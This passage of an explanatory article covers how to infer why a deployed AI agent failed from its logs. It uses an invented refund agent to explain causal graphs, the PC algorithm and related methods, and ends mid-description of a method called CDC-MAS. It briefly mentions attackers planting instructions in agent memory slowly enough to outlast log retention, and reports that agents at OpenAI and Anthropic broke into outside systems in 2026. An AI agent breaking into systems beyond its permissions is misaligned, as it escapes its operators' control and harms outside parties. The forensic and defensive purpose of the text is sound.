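# Inferring why a deployed AI agent misbehaved from its logs alone

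## What an agent's log records and what it means to ask why a run failed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by sending messages and calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. It uses the results to choose its next action. When an agent fails or does harm, the only evidence for finding out why is often the log, the stored record of what the agent did. Inferring causes from logs draws on software engineering, where people have long read logs to find faults, and on the statistical theory of causation, which sets limits on what anyone can conclude from observing a system without intervening in it.

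A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final outcome. A step is one action by the agent, either a message or a tool call, and its result. The context is all the input the model receives when it chooses a step: its instructions, the history of the run so far and the results of its tool calls. "Trace" and "transcript" are other names for the log.

Take an invented case. The customer-service agent of an online shop gets a message from a customer whose $60 headphones arrived broken. The same customer has also bought a $900 laptop, which works. The run has five steps:

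1. The agent asks the order database for the customer's orders. The database is overloaded and refuses the call.
2. The agent repeats the call and gets a list with both orders.
3. The agent opens the record of the laptop order instead of the headphone order.
4. The agent calls the refund tool with the laptop's order number, and the payment provider confirms a refund of $900.
5. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

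An ordinary log monitor would flag step 1, which produced an error, but not step 3, which didn't. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent System Operations* that fault-finding methods from conventional software work poorly on agents, partly because an agent can finish its task without any visible abnormality and still have done the wrong thing.

### What a log contains and what it lacks

A good log of the refund run would include the shop's standing instructions to the agent (the system prompt), the customer's message, every tool call with its arguments and result, any reasoning the model wrote before acting, the model version, and a timestamp for each step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It recommends also keeping records from the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's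 input and carries out its tool calls. A coding agent, for example, may leave a bug in place only because the scaffolding passed on some of the error messages and not others.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, call for logging even more because they are concerned with attacks. Drawing on 23 experts, they recommend recording everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the origin of each outside document, the identity under which each tool call ran, and as much of the context as possible throughout the run. Recording the context throughout matters because manipulated text may be there only briefly and be gone once the run ends.

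Actual logs record less. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timing. Fewer keep the reasoning behind an action or the permissions that governed it, and exchanges between agents often go unrecorded. Legal requirements will help only a little. The European Union's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but this requirement takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act also prescribes no fields for tool calls or memory writes. An attacker may also plant instructions in an agent's memory gradually over more than six months, by which time the earliest logs could have been deleted.

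Even a careful operator will fail to record some of what determined a step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) divides the situation at any step into the history visible to the agent, the state of its environment, and the state of the running process, such as the current position in a stream of random numbers. A log mainly records the visible history. The refund log shows what the order database returned, which may differ from what the database contained. It probably lacks the sampling seed, the number that fixes the random draws used to pick a language model's words. If the shop rents its model from another company, the log may also lack the server's configuration and the model's full reasoning.

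Such omissions can matter even when the record looks complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment at 24 points, restored each one and compared what followed with the original continuation. The restored snapshots matched the originals by digital fingerprint, but what followed diverged at 9 of the 24 points when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number stream. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 continuations matched. The test did not involve a language model, so it does not show how much such an omission would change a model's behaviour.

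Records kept by others can fill some gaps in an agent's log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes the logs of the deployer, here the shop, from those of the tool provider, here the payment company. The shop's log better shows how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the payment company's log better shows what the tool itself caused. *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes in its review of benchmarks, some of which hide the agent's inputs, that full execution traces improve results in finding the step at fault.

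### Who has to work from the log alone

An engineer who can restore the agent to an earlier step and let it choose again can gather evidence that no log contains. Many people who need to know why a run failed cannot do this. Outside investigators often lack access to the system, and sometimes to the log. Ezell and colleagues found that public incident databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, which leave out activity logs and system details. The records may also no longer exist. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

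Companies that build on a closed model are somewhat better off, since they have their own logs and can send the model new requests. But they do not control the servers, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models. If the provider has since retired the model, the company cannot rerun it at all. Some actions also cannot be undone. The $900 has left the shop's account and the order database has changed, so a second attempt would start from different conditions. Pustozerova and colleagues add that agents combine tools and data sources on the fly, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

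### Three meanings of "why"

The question "Why did the agent refund the laptop?" can be about wrong refunds in general, this one run, or what the agent was trying to do, and in this case each has a different answer.

Suppose the shop finds that overload of the order database makes wrong refunds more frequent across runs. Ezell and colleagues sort possible factors like this into three groups: system factors, such as training data, system prompts and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as ambiguous requests or broken tools; and cognitive errors, which are observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts. In one of their examples, which is close to the refund case, a customer-support agent falls back on generic advice whenever rate limits block its access to the order history.

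Now suppose the overload made no difference in this run, and the agent would have opened the laptop record even if its first call had gone through. Then step 3 caused the failure, because the customer would have received $60 if the agent had opened the headphone order there.

Lawyers have long kept these two questions apart. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a suit by more than three thousand women who claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had done so in their own cases. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg and left it open for 80 mg. In the two test cases, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish the individual claim. Philosophers call the general kind type causation and the individual kind token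 causation. Dawid and Musio point out that the individual question is odd because no event is in doubt. The patient took the drug and developed diabetes, and only the relation between the two is uncertain. In the same way, an investigator can know every step of the refund run and still not know what caused the refund.

What the agent intended is another separate question, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for it. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. The loss of the car was a side effect,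 because he would still light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

In the refund case, if the agent would have been just as ready to pay $60 had that been guaranteed to settle the complaint, it was trying to settle the complaint and the extra $840 was a side effect. If it would have paid $900 even then, it had some other aim, perhaps one instilled by training that rewarded generosity. Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that relies on behaviour alone and so avoids claims about the agent's internal workings. The two versions agree only if the agent adapts optimally to every change in its situation, which is a strong assumption here because the agent had just mixed up two orders. Identifying an agent's aims became a practical problem in 2026, when investigators had to explain why agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems.

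### Causes, interventions and graphs

Each of these questions is about how one thing would change if another were different. In the theory of causation that most work on agents relies on, X is a cause of Y if intervening from outside to change X, without altering how the rest of the system works, would change Y or its probability.

The words "from outside" matter because something else can cause both refused database calls and wrong refunds. Suppose the shop holds a sale. Its database is overloaded more often and refuses more calls, and its customers have more orders open at once, which makes the orders easier to confuse. Wrong refunds will then be correlated with refused calls even if the refusals don't cause them. Making the database refuse calls at random, on busy and quiet days alike, would remove that correlation.

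A structural causal model puts this into mathematics. It is a set of variables in which each is produced by its direct causes plus noise. For the shop, let S stand for whether a sale is on, L for whether the database refuses the first call, N for the number of open orders and W for whether the refund is wrong:

- S ← U_S
- L ← f_L(S, U_L)
- N ← f_N(S, U_N)
- W ← f_W(L, N, U_W)

The arrow means "gets its value from". Each f is a mechanism, and each U stands for everything outside the model that affects the corresponding variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define the full model as the outside variables, the inside variables, the mechanisms, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. In the simplest models the U terms are independent of one another. Bareinboim and colleagues also allow them to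 be linked, so the model can include an unrecorded factor that influences two recorded ones.

The causal graph shows the same model as a drawing, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects: S → L, S → N, L → W and N → W. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. This graph has none from S to W, so the analyst is assuming that a sale affects refunds only through overload and the number of open orders. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on the choice of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. If the analyst added a variable for the order record the agent opened, it would come between L and W.

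An intervention, written do(L = 1), replaces the equation for L with L ← 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Its effects travel only forward along the arrows, so forcing the database to refuse a call can change the refund but cannot start a sale. P(W | L = 1), the frequency of wrong refunds among runs in which a refusal happened to occur, may therefore differ from P(W | do(L = 1)), the frequency if someone forced a refusal in every run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this idea to a single run, treating the agent's steps as the variables and the resampling of one step as the intervention.

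### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges questions about cause and effect on three levels.

| Level | Question in the refund case | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | Are wrong refunds more common in runs with a refused call? | Logs of many runs |
| Intervention (doing) | Would wrong refunds become rarer if the shop prevented refusals? | An experiment, or logs combined with causal assumptions |
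| Counterfactual (imagining) | Given that this call met a refusal and this refund was wrong, would the refund have been right without the refusal? | Knowledge of the mechanisms themselves |

According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions are usually forward-looking and counterfactual questions backward-looking. Asking which factors raise the failure rate is an interventional question, while asking which step caused a particular failure is a counterfactual one.

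Bareinboim and colleagues use an imaginary drug to show how much the answers at different levels can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Doctors give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this example only resistant patients have. The drug therefore looks excellent in the medical records, where 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody could. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. The answer is about 2%, which Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate only because they had written the equations themselves. No experiment could measure it, because it would require treating patients who have already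 died untreated.

The example illustrates a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level cannot settle every question on the levels above. More data of the same kind does not help, but outside knowledge can, such as a causal graph that the analyst has good reason to trust.

Even a perfect experiment may not settle what caused a particular failure. Suppose the shop refuses database calls at random and finds wrong refunds in 10% of runs with a refusal and 5% of runs without one. For a given wrong refund after a refusal, the probability that the refusal caused it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. It is 50% if every run that would go wrong without a refusal would also go wrong with one, because half the failures after a refusal would then have happened anyway. It is 100% if a refusal would have prevented every failure that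 happens without one, because none of the failures after a refusal would then have happened anyway.

More detail about the individual case can narrow such a range, as Dawid and Musio show, but in general does not reduce it to a single value. A log is rich in one kind of detail, the events between a suspected cause and the outcome. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) examined what evidence of that kind adds and found that, even under ideal conditions, the gain can be modest. In the refund run, the error message from the refusal at step 1 was still in the context when the model opened the wrong record at step 3, so the fact that the second call returned both orders does not rule out the refusal as a cause. We know the refusal made no difference only because the invented case stipulates it. An investigator with a real log could not assume this, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp hold that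 nobody can distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it by reading a finished transcript.

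## How causal discovery builds a graph from many logged runs

The analyst of the overloaded database drew the causal graph from background knowledge. Causal discovery means inferring the graph from data instead. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe it as statistical estimation of which arrows exist and which way they point. It needs many runs, because we can detect dependence between two variables only from how their values vary together across runs.

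The analyst starts by turning the logs into a table with one row per run and one column per variable. Suppose the refund agent now looks up the shop's refund policy before it pays. For each run the analyst records whether the customer's request was ambiguous (A), whether the agent opened the wrong policy document (D) and whether the refund was wrong (W). In this invented case, 30% of requests are ambiguous. The agent opens the wrong document in 50% of runs with an ambiguous request and in 10% of runs with a clear one. It pays a wrong refund in 60% of runs with the wrong document and in 5% of runs with the right one, however the customer phrased the request. The true graph is therefore the chain A → D → W, but the analyst sees only the counts. For 10,000 runs that match these percentages exactly, they are:

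| Request | Document | Runs | Wrong refunds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Wrong | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| Ambiguous | Right | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |
| Clear | Wrong | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Clear | Right | 6,300 | 315 | 5% |

Wrong refunds follow 32.5% of ambiguous requests and 10.5% of clear ones, so ambiguity predicts wrong refunds. But once the analyst knows which document the agent opened, knowing whether the request was ambiguous doesn't improve the prediction. The wrong-refund rate is 60% in both rows with the wrong document and 5% in both rows with the right one. In statistical terms, A and W are dependent, but independent conditional on D. Many discovery methods search for patterns like this.

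### The premises

Such patterns reveal causes only under certain assumptions. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a founding book of the field, lists the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness among its axioms. The standard methods also require three other assumptions.

1. The causal Markov condition. Given the values of its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that it does not itself affect. In the shop, ambiguity carries no further information about the refund once the document is known.
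2. Causal faithfulness. Every independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection, and none comes from influences that happen to cancel out. (This has nothing to do with whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to what produced its action.)
3. No hidden common causes. The table includes every variable that directly affects two or more of the others. This premise also goes by the name of causal sufficiency.
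4. Independent samples from one unchanging system. No run influences another, and the same mechanisms produced them all. A shop breaks this premise if it switches to a new model halfway through, or if its agent carries memories from one customer to the next.
5. Reliable independence tests. From a limited number of runs, the analyst's tests correctly decide which variables are independent.

Under the Markov condition, arrows missing from the graph imply independences in the data. Discovery has to work from the data to the graph, so it needs faithfulness, which lets it infer missing arrows from independences. Most methods also require a graph without loops, which is easy to satisfy when each variable has a fixed place in the run.

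### The PC algorithm on the refund agent

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest methods. The premises imply that two variables have an arrow between them exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent. The algorithm therefore starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the links that fail this test. Glymour and colleagues describe the steps, which run as follows on the refund data.

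1. Draw a line between every pair: A – D, D – W and A – W.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent outright. All three pairs are dependent, so all three lines stay.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent given a third. A and W are independent given D, so the line A – W goes. A and D remain dependent given W: among runs with a wrong refund, the document was wrong in 92% of those with an ambiguous request and 57% of those with a clear one. D and W remain dependent given A.
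4. Repeat with sets of two variables, then three, and so on. With three variables in all, there is nothing left to test.
5. Look for common effects. Wherever two unlinked variables both have a line to a third, point both arrows at the third, unless it belonged to the set that made the other two independent. D did make A and W independent, so it gets no arrows.
6. Extend the arrows. If X → Y – Z and there is no line between X and Z, then the last line must be Y → Z, since Y would otherwise be a common effect that the previous step had missed. The refund graph has no arrows to extend.

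PC's output is A – D – W, without arrows. It correctly shows that any connection between ambiguity and wrong refunds runs through the document, but it doesn't show the direction of influence.

### Graphs that look alike, and one that does not

Three graphs fit this result: the true chain A → D → W, its reverse A ← D ← W, and the fork A ← D → W, in which the document affects both other variables. They form a Markov equivalence class because they all imply the same independences.

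The fork and the reverse chain can also reproduce the table of 10,000 runs, apart from rounding. In the fork, the agent opens the wrong document in 22% of runs. Requests are ambiguous in 68.2% of those runs and 19.2% of the rest, and the refund rates stay at 60% and 5%. The reverse chain starts from a wrong refund in 17.1% of runs and works backwards. More logs would not help choose between the three graphs, since all of them predict the same logs.

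A common effect leaves a different pattern. Suppose the logs also show whether the document search was using an outdated index (I), as it does in 20% of runs, whatever the customer writes. The agent opens the wrong document with these probabilities:

| | Outdated index | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 90% | 40% |
| Clear request | 30% | 5% |

These average to the earlier 50% and 10%. Ambiguity and the index are independent across all runs, but they are dependent among runs with the wrong document. In those runs, 56% of requests were ambiguous when the index was outdated, and 77% when it was current. If the index was current, something else must explain the wrong document, so ambiguity becomes more likely. Learning the middle variable creates a dependence here, whereas in a chain or a fork it removes one.

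PC removes the line between A and I without conditioning on D, so it draws A → D ← I. It then directs the remaining line as D → W. Adding one variable therefore lets PC determine the direction of every line in the graph.

The log also contains timestamps, which are a simpler way to determine the direction of each arrow. The request arrives before the agent opens a document, and the refund comes last. Causes do not follow their effects, so the only possible graph is the chain from request to document to refund. This works in general because graphs in one equivalence class have the same lines and differ only in the directions of their arrows, so a complete time order rules out all but one. But the order must apply to the variables as recorded. If a reviewer labels requests as ambiguous after reading the whole run, a wrong refund at the end may influence the label. Time order also cannot show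 whether a line belongs in the graph at all. Ambiguity comes before the wrong refund and correlates with it, yet no arrow connects them directly.

Small samples can also mislead PC in a less obvious way. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* cautions that a single wrong independence test can affect the entire structure. In 50 runs of the refund agent with the expected proportions, about 5 of 15 ambiguous requests and 4 of 35 clear ones end in a wrong refund. A standard test at the 5% level would not detect that difference. PC would then remove the line A – W at step 2 without conditioning on D, so it would treat D as a common effect of A and W. It would output A → D ← W, in which wrong refunds cause the agent to open the wrong document. Timestamps would expose this mistake. Glymour and colleagues also suggest rerunning the algorithm on random resamples of the data. If the graph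 keeps changing, the result is not trustworthy, although a stable graph may still be wrong.

### Other methods and what they assume

Score-based search measures how well a whole graph fits the data instead of running a sequence of tests. Greedy Equivalence Search, the best-known version, starts with no lines, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score, and then removes lines when doing so improves the score further. A common score is the log-likelihood of the data minus (k/2) log N, where k is the number of free parameters and N the number of runs. Adding the arrow A → W to the refund chain raises k from 5 to 7 without improving the fit, so the score falls by log 10,000, or about 9.2. The chain, its reverse and the fork all score the same. To calculate a likelihood, the analyst must also assume a form for the distributions, but Glymour and colleagues note that the search needs a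 somewhat weaker condition than faithfulness. It still assumes that there are no hidden common causes. FCI, a relative of PC, drops that assumption and returns a less definite graph.

Some methods, unlike PC, can find the direction of an arrow between just two variables. One of them, LiNGAM (linear, non-Gaussian, acyclic model), assumes that an effect is a multiple of its cause plus independent noise, Y = bX + ε, and that the cause and the noise are not both Gaussian (bell-shaped). X might be the length of an agent's context and Y the time the model takes to respond.

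For example, let b = 1, so that Y = X + ε, and let X and ε each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of X, Y can fall anywhere in a range of width 1. But the width of the range for X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X can be anything from 0 to 1, whereas if Y is 1.9, X must be at least 0.9. The prediction error is therefore independent of the predictor only when we predict the effect from the cause, which reveals the direction. If the variables were Gaussian, the error would be independent in both directions, and we could not tell from the data which variable was the cause.

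LiNGAM does not assume faithfulness, but its basic version assumes there are no hidden common causes. It suits durations and token counts better than yes-or-no variables such as those in the refund table. Glymour and colleagues say that causal direction is generally hard to recover from discrete data unless the analyst knows the form of the mechanism.

Logs can also form a time series, such as hourly counts of refused database calls and wrong refunds. One busy hour tends to follow another, so the samples are not independent, as the method assumes they are. In *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017) simulated series of this kind and analyzed them using tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate. For some strongly self-correlated variables, PC's false-alarm rate reached 25%.

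The PCMCI method has two stages. For each variable, the first stage treats the recent past of every variable, including its own, as a candidate cause. It discards candidates that show no association with the variable, then those that become independent of it given the strongest remaining candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on. The second stage tests each possible link while conditioning on the remaining candidate causes of both variables, so that the effect of a variable's own past isn't mistaken for the influence of another variable.

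Runge and colleagues illustrated the gain with the El Niño climate pattern. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures in British Columbia, not the other way round, yet monthly data from 1979 to 2017 show correlations in both directions. Conditioning on the whole past gets the direction right. But when the researchers added seven artificial variables that had no effect on British Columbia, this approach found the link in only 40% of simulations, while PCMCI found it in more than 80%.

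PCMCI assumes that causes take time to act and that there are no hidden common causes. *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI* adds a third assumption, stationarity, which means the mechanisms stay the same over time. Other methods relax this assumption by treating time as a variable. Hourly counts would be a poor choice for the refund agent because a refused call can affect a refund within seconds, and Glymour and colleagues point out that delayed influences look simultaneous when the data are too coarse.

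No benchmark identifies the best method for a new system. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,200 simulated systems with known graphs, some random and others modelled on operational processes or scientific formulas. They compared classical algorithms with neural networks, including some pretrained on large collections of simulated systems. The rankings differed between families of systems, and methods that did well on random systems did not reliably do well on the others.

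Discovery can still produce a useful shortlist. Glymour and colleagues describe a study of which genes affect when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers, with data on 21,326 genes from only 47 samples. Five of the 25 genes ranked highest by a procedure based on PC were already known causes. Researchers could test nine of the others in mutant plants. Four of those also affected flowering time, but it took the experiments to identify them.

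### Why observation does not fix the effects of interventions

The choice between equivalent graphs matters when the shop wants to fix the problem. Wrong refunds currently occur in 17.1% of runs. The table shows what that rate would become under two remedies, depending on which model is true.

| Model | Every request made clear | Right document always supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → D → W | 10.5% | 5% |
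| Fork: A ← D → W | 17.1% | 5% |
| Reverse chain: A ← D ← W | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| One hidden factor sets A, D and W | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The last row describes a hypothetical system that starts each new run by drawing a card from a deck of 10,000, one for each run in the logs. The card sets the request, the document and the refund. None of the three affects the others, so neither remedy works, yet the resulting logs have the same statistics as the real ones.

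Bareinboim and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove part of their causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns Pearl's three levels. For any structural causal model whose variables depend on one another, they build a second model in which a single outside factor drives every variable. It matches the original in every observation but differs in the effects of interventions. If the variables are all independent, the second model instead has an added effect that doesn't change the observations. Observational data therefore never determine the effects of every intervention.

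Interventional data can settle counterfactual questions in exceptional cases, such as when one variable copies another without noise. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being such a case. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the corresponding result about observational data as essentially a formal statement that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

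In the refund case, assumptions can rule out the rival models. Time order rules out the fork and the reverse chain, and the assumption of no hidden common causes rules out the deck of cards. That leaves the chain, which forecasts 10.5% and 5%. But the shop should be no more confident in those forecasts than it is that nothing unrecorded connects the three variables, and it cannot establish that from the counts alone.

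### How few experiments would settle the graph

Even without timestamps, one experiment could distinguish the chain, the fork and the reverse chain. Suppose the shop randomly chose which document the agent receives. In the chain, the document would still predict wrong refunds but would no longer predict ambiguity. In the fork, it would predict both, and in the reverse chain, only ambiguity.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to identify the causal relations among N variables. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, with the logarithm rounded down, and the worst case requires that many. That is 4 experiments for 8 variables and 10 for 1,000. Randomising one variable at a time takes up to N − 1 experiments,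 which is 7 for 8 variables and 999 for 1,000.

Testing many pairs of variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. To find the direction of an arrow between two variables, the experimenter randomises one and leaves the other alone. Leaving both alone helps show whether they are linked at all. With 8 variables, the experimenter randomises four of them, then two from each group of four, then one from each remaining pair. By then, every pair has had one variable randomised while the other was left alone at least once. A final round of observation, with nothing randomised, shows which variables are linked. More experiments are needed if only a few variables can be randomised at a time. For example, 16 variables take 7 experiments when the limit is four at once, compared with 5 when there is no limit.

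Each "experiment" here is a batch of runs large enough to reveal every dependence. The result also assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which runs enter the data. Existing logs can serve as the observational experiment, but they cannot replace the others unless the shop happened to randomise something when the runs were logged.

### Whether language models can discover causes

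Language models contain a lot of knowledge about how the world works, so researchers have tried using them for causal discovery. Some researchers give the model only the names of the variables. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* with the Asia network, a standard example with eight yes-or-no variables about lung disease. Most models produced too many links. Several included a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness, even when the description explained that disease comes in between.

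GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, but the example is well known and may have been in its training data. The scores also depended heavily on the descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 out of 1 with names alone and 0.84 with text that hinted at the structure. A graph made this way may be a good guess about how refund agents usually fail, but it contains no evidence from the shop's own runs.

The Corr2Cause benchmark is a purer test of reasoning. It states correlations and independences in words, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report scores of 27 to 34 out of 100 for models asked directly. Scores rose to between 73 and 93 when an outside program kept a list of candidate graphs, asked the model what would change if someone set a particular variable, and updated the odds of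 each graph after each answer. Nobody carried out these interventions. The model answered from the same written statements, so the improvement came from better use of the same evidence.

Roy and Parbhoo also offer a proof that ordinary training cannot overcome the problem. The proof covers only an idealised form of training in which a model's internal features barely change, and their main illustration wrongly treats a chain and a fork as distinguishable by observation. They also built a harder benchmark with up to 24 variables, but every correct answer in it is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

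Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that a language model should never decide whether a causal link exists or which way it points. They found that language models make poor use of numerical data, which the models process as pieces of text, and that putting parts of the right answer into the prompt can inflate results. They would let the model suggest where to search, but choose the graph using a score calculated from the data. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) adds that a causal conclusion is valuable only if people know which assumptions, data and algorithms support it, which is another reason to limit the model's role. The objection about numbers applies less to agents that can write and run their own analysis code, but their conclusions still depend on the assumptions of whatever method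 they run.

Agents can also run experiments if they have a system to work on. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated production systems whose output had dropped. Each agent could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. *ACED* assigned each control's causal role at random, to make background knowledge unreliable, and used systems designed so that repairs chosen from correlations alone would usually fail. To pass, an agent had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

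Opus 5.5 correctly answered 98% of the questions that named the cause and effect to examine. Working out what to test was harder. The strongest models usually tried the right controls but often missed the setting or combination that worked. Agents that found a working repair almost always recommended it, but they rarely found one for systems with two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair for 6% of these systems, Opus 5.5 for 2% and GPT-6.1 Sol for none.

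## What happens when causal discovery is applied to agent traces

Causal discovery was easy in the refund agent example because the analyst had 10,000 runs of one task and three yes-or-no facts about each run. Real agent logs are mostly text, the runs differ in length and content, and an investigator may have only one failure to explain.

### Turning text into variables

Someone first has to decide which features of a transcript become columns in the table. Software can fill some columns directly from the log, such as whether a tool call returned an error or how long a step took. Others require judgement, such as whether a request was ambiguous. With thousands of transcripts, a language model will probably fill in those columns.

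Each column has to mean the same thing in every run. A column for what the agent did at step 3 doesn't, because step 3 may be a database lookup in one run and an apology in another. A column for whether the agent opened the wrong policy document keeps its meaning across runs, but it has no value in a run where the agent opened no document.

A single failed run gives only one row of data, which is too little for causal discovery. Collecting many runs of similar tasks provides more rows, and this suits agents that repeat a fixed workflow. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026), for example, uses many logs of the same workflow to learn which steps must come before others. It does this better when the logs vary more. If the refund agent looked up the customer's order before the policy in every logged run, an analyst couldn't tell from the logs whether that sequence was necessary.

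The collection must include successful runs. If it contains only failures, the outcome is the same in every row, so the data cannot show what makes failure more likely. Keeping only failures also creates misleading correlations. In the refund logs, whether a request was ambiguous is independent of whether the search index was outdated. Among wrong refunds alone, however, 52% of requests were ambiguous when the index was outdated and 60% when it was current.

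The other way to get more rows is to treat the steps of a run as repeated samples. A run of 100 steps contains 99 pairs of consecutive steps, though the five-step refund run would supply only four. *CausalPlan* (2025) treats an agent's previous action and current state as possible causes of its next action. This approach only works if the agent picks from the same set of actions throughout and chooses the same way at step 95 as at step 5. The resulting graph describes the agent's habits, which may not explain one unusual choice.

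### What labelling errors do to the graph

Suppose a language model labels which document the refund agent opened and gets 10% of the labels wrong at random. The true graph is still the chain from ambiguous request to wrong document to wrong refund. The table shows how often refunds go wrong in each group of runs.

| Request | Document, according to the label | Wrong refunds, all labels correct | Wrong refunds, 10% of labels wrong |
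|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Wrong | 60% | 54.5% |
| Clear | Wrong | 60% | 32.5% |
| Ambiguous | Right | 5% | 10.5% |
| Clear | Right | 5% | 5.7% |

With the faulty labels, ambiguity appears to strongly affect whether a refund is wrong, even among runs with the same label. When a request was clear, a "wrong document" label is more likely to be a mistake, so fewer of those refunds go wrong. The PC algorithm would therefore keep the line between ambiguity and wrong refunds, and timestamps would turn it into an arrow, implying a direct effect that does not exist. More runs would make this false arrow look more certain.

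Labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. If one model fills in several columns from the same transcript, a single misreading can affect them all, and the columns will be correlated for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Why few independences remain

Any earlier step still in a model's context can influence the next step. *CausalFlow* (2026) models each step in a trace as depending on all the steps before it. A run of 10 steps then has 45 possible causal arrows between steps, and a run of 130 has 8,385.

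If every step directly affects every later step, the PC algorithm has no edges to remove. Timestamps then set the direction of every edge, and the finished graph shows only that earlier steps affect later ones.

In practice a model ignores much of its context, so some arrows will be missing, but finding out which ones takes a lot of data. To test whether step 1 directly affects step 10, the analyst must hold the eight steps in between constant. Even if each of those steps were a single yes-or-no variable, they would have 256 combinations, and the analyst would need to compare runs within them. Assuming a simple mathematical relationship between the steps reduces the number of runs required, but the result then depends on that assumption too.

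Other arrows are missing by design. In a multi-agent system, where several agents divide up a task, one agent may never receive another's messages. But the analyst can learn this from the software without using statistics.

Assuming that a step depends only on the material it mentions makes the graph sparser, but it can leave out real influences. *CausalFlow* implements a similar rule, in which a reasoning step depends on the previous reasoning step and on the observations it refers to. In the refund run, this rule could leave out any direct influence of the refused database call on the choice of the wrong order, because the model didn't mention the refusal. *CausalFlow* also replaces individual steps and executes the rest of the run again, so it does not rely on the graph alone.

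### CDC-MAS, a causal discovery method for agents

Ma, Zhu and colleagues tried to overcome these difficulties in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Their framework first looks for the agent responsible for a failure, then uses an algorithm called CDC-MAS to find the responsible step.

1. Describe each step with four groups of features: its technical difficulty, its interactions with other agents, its timing, and how well its content fits the rest of the run.
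2. Use a neural network to compress information about the task, the agents' settings and the course of the run into a list of numbers, the context vector. It is meant to capture influences on the whole run, such as a difficult task, and to allow for mechanisms that change.
3. Test which features are independent given the context vector, and draw lines between those that are not.
4. Use the context vector again to turn the lines into arrows. The paper's main text gives this as the aim but no rule for choosing a direction.
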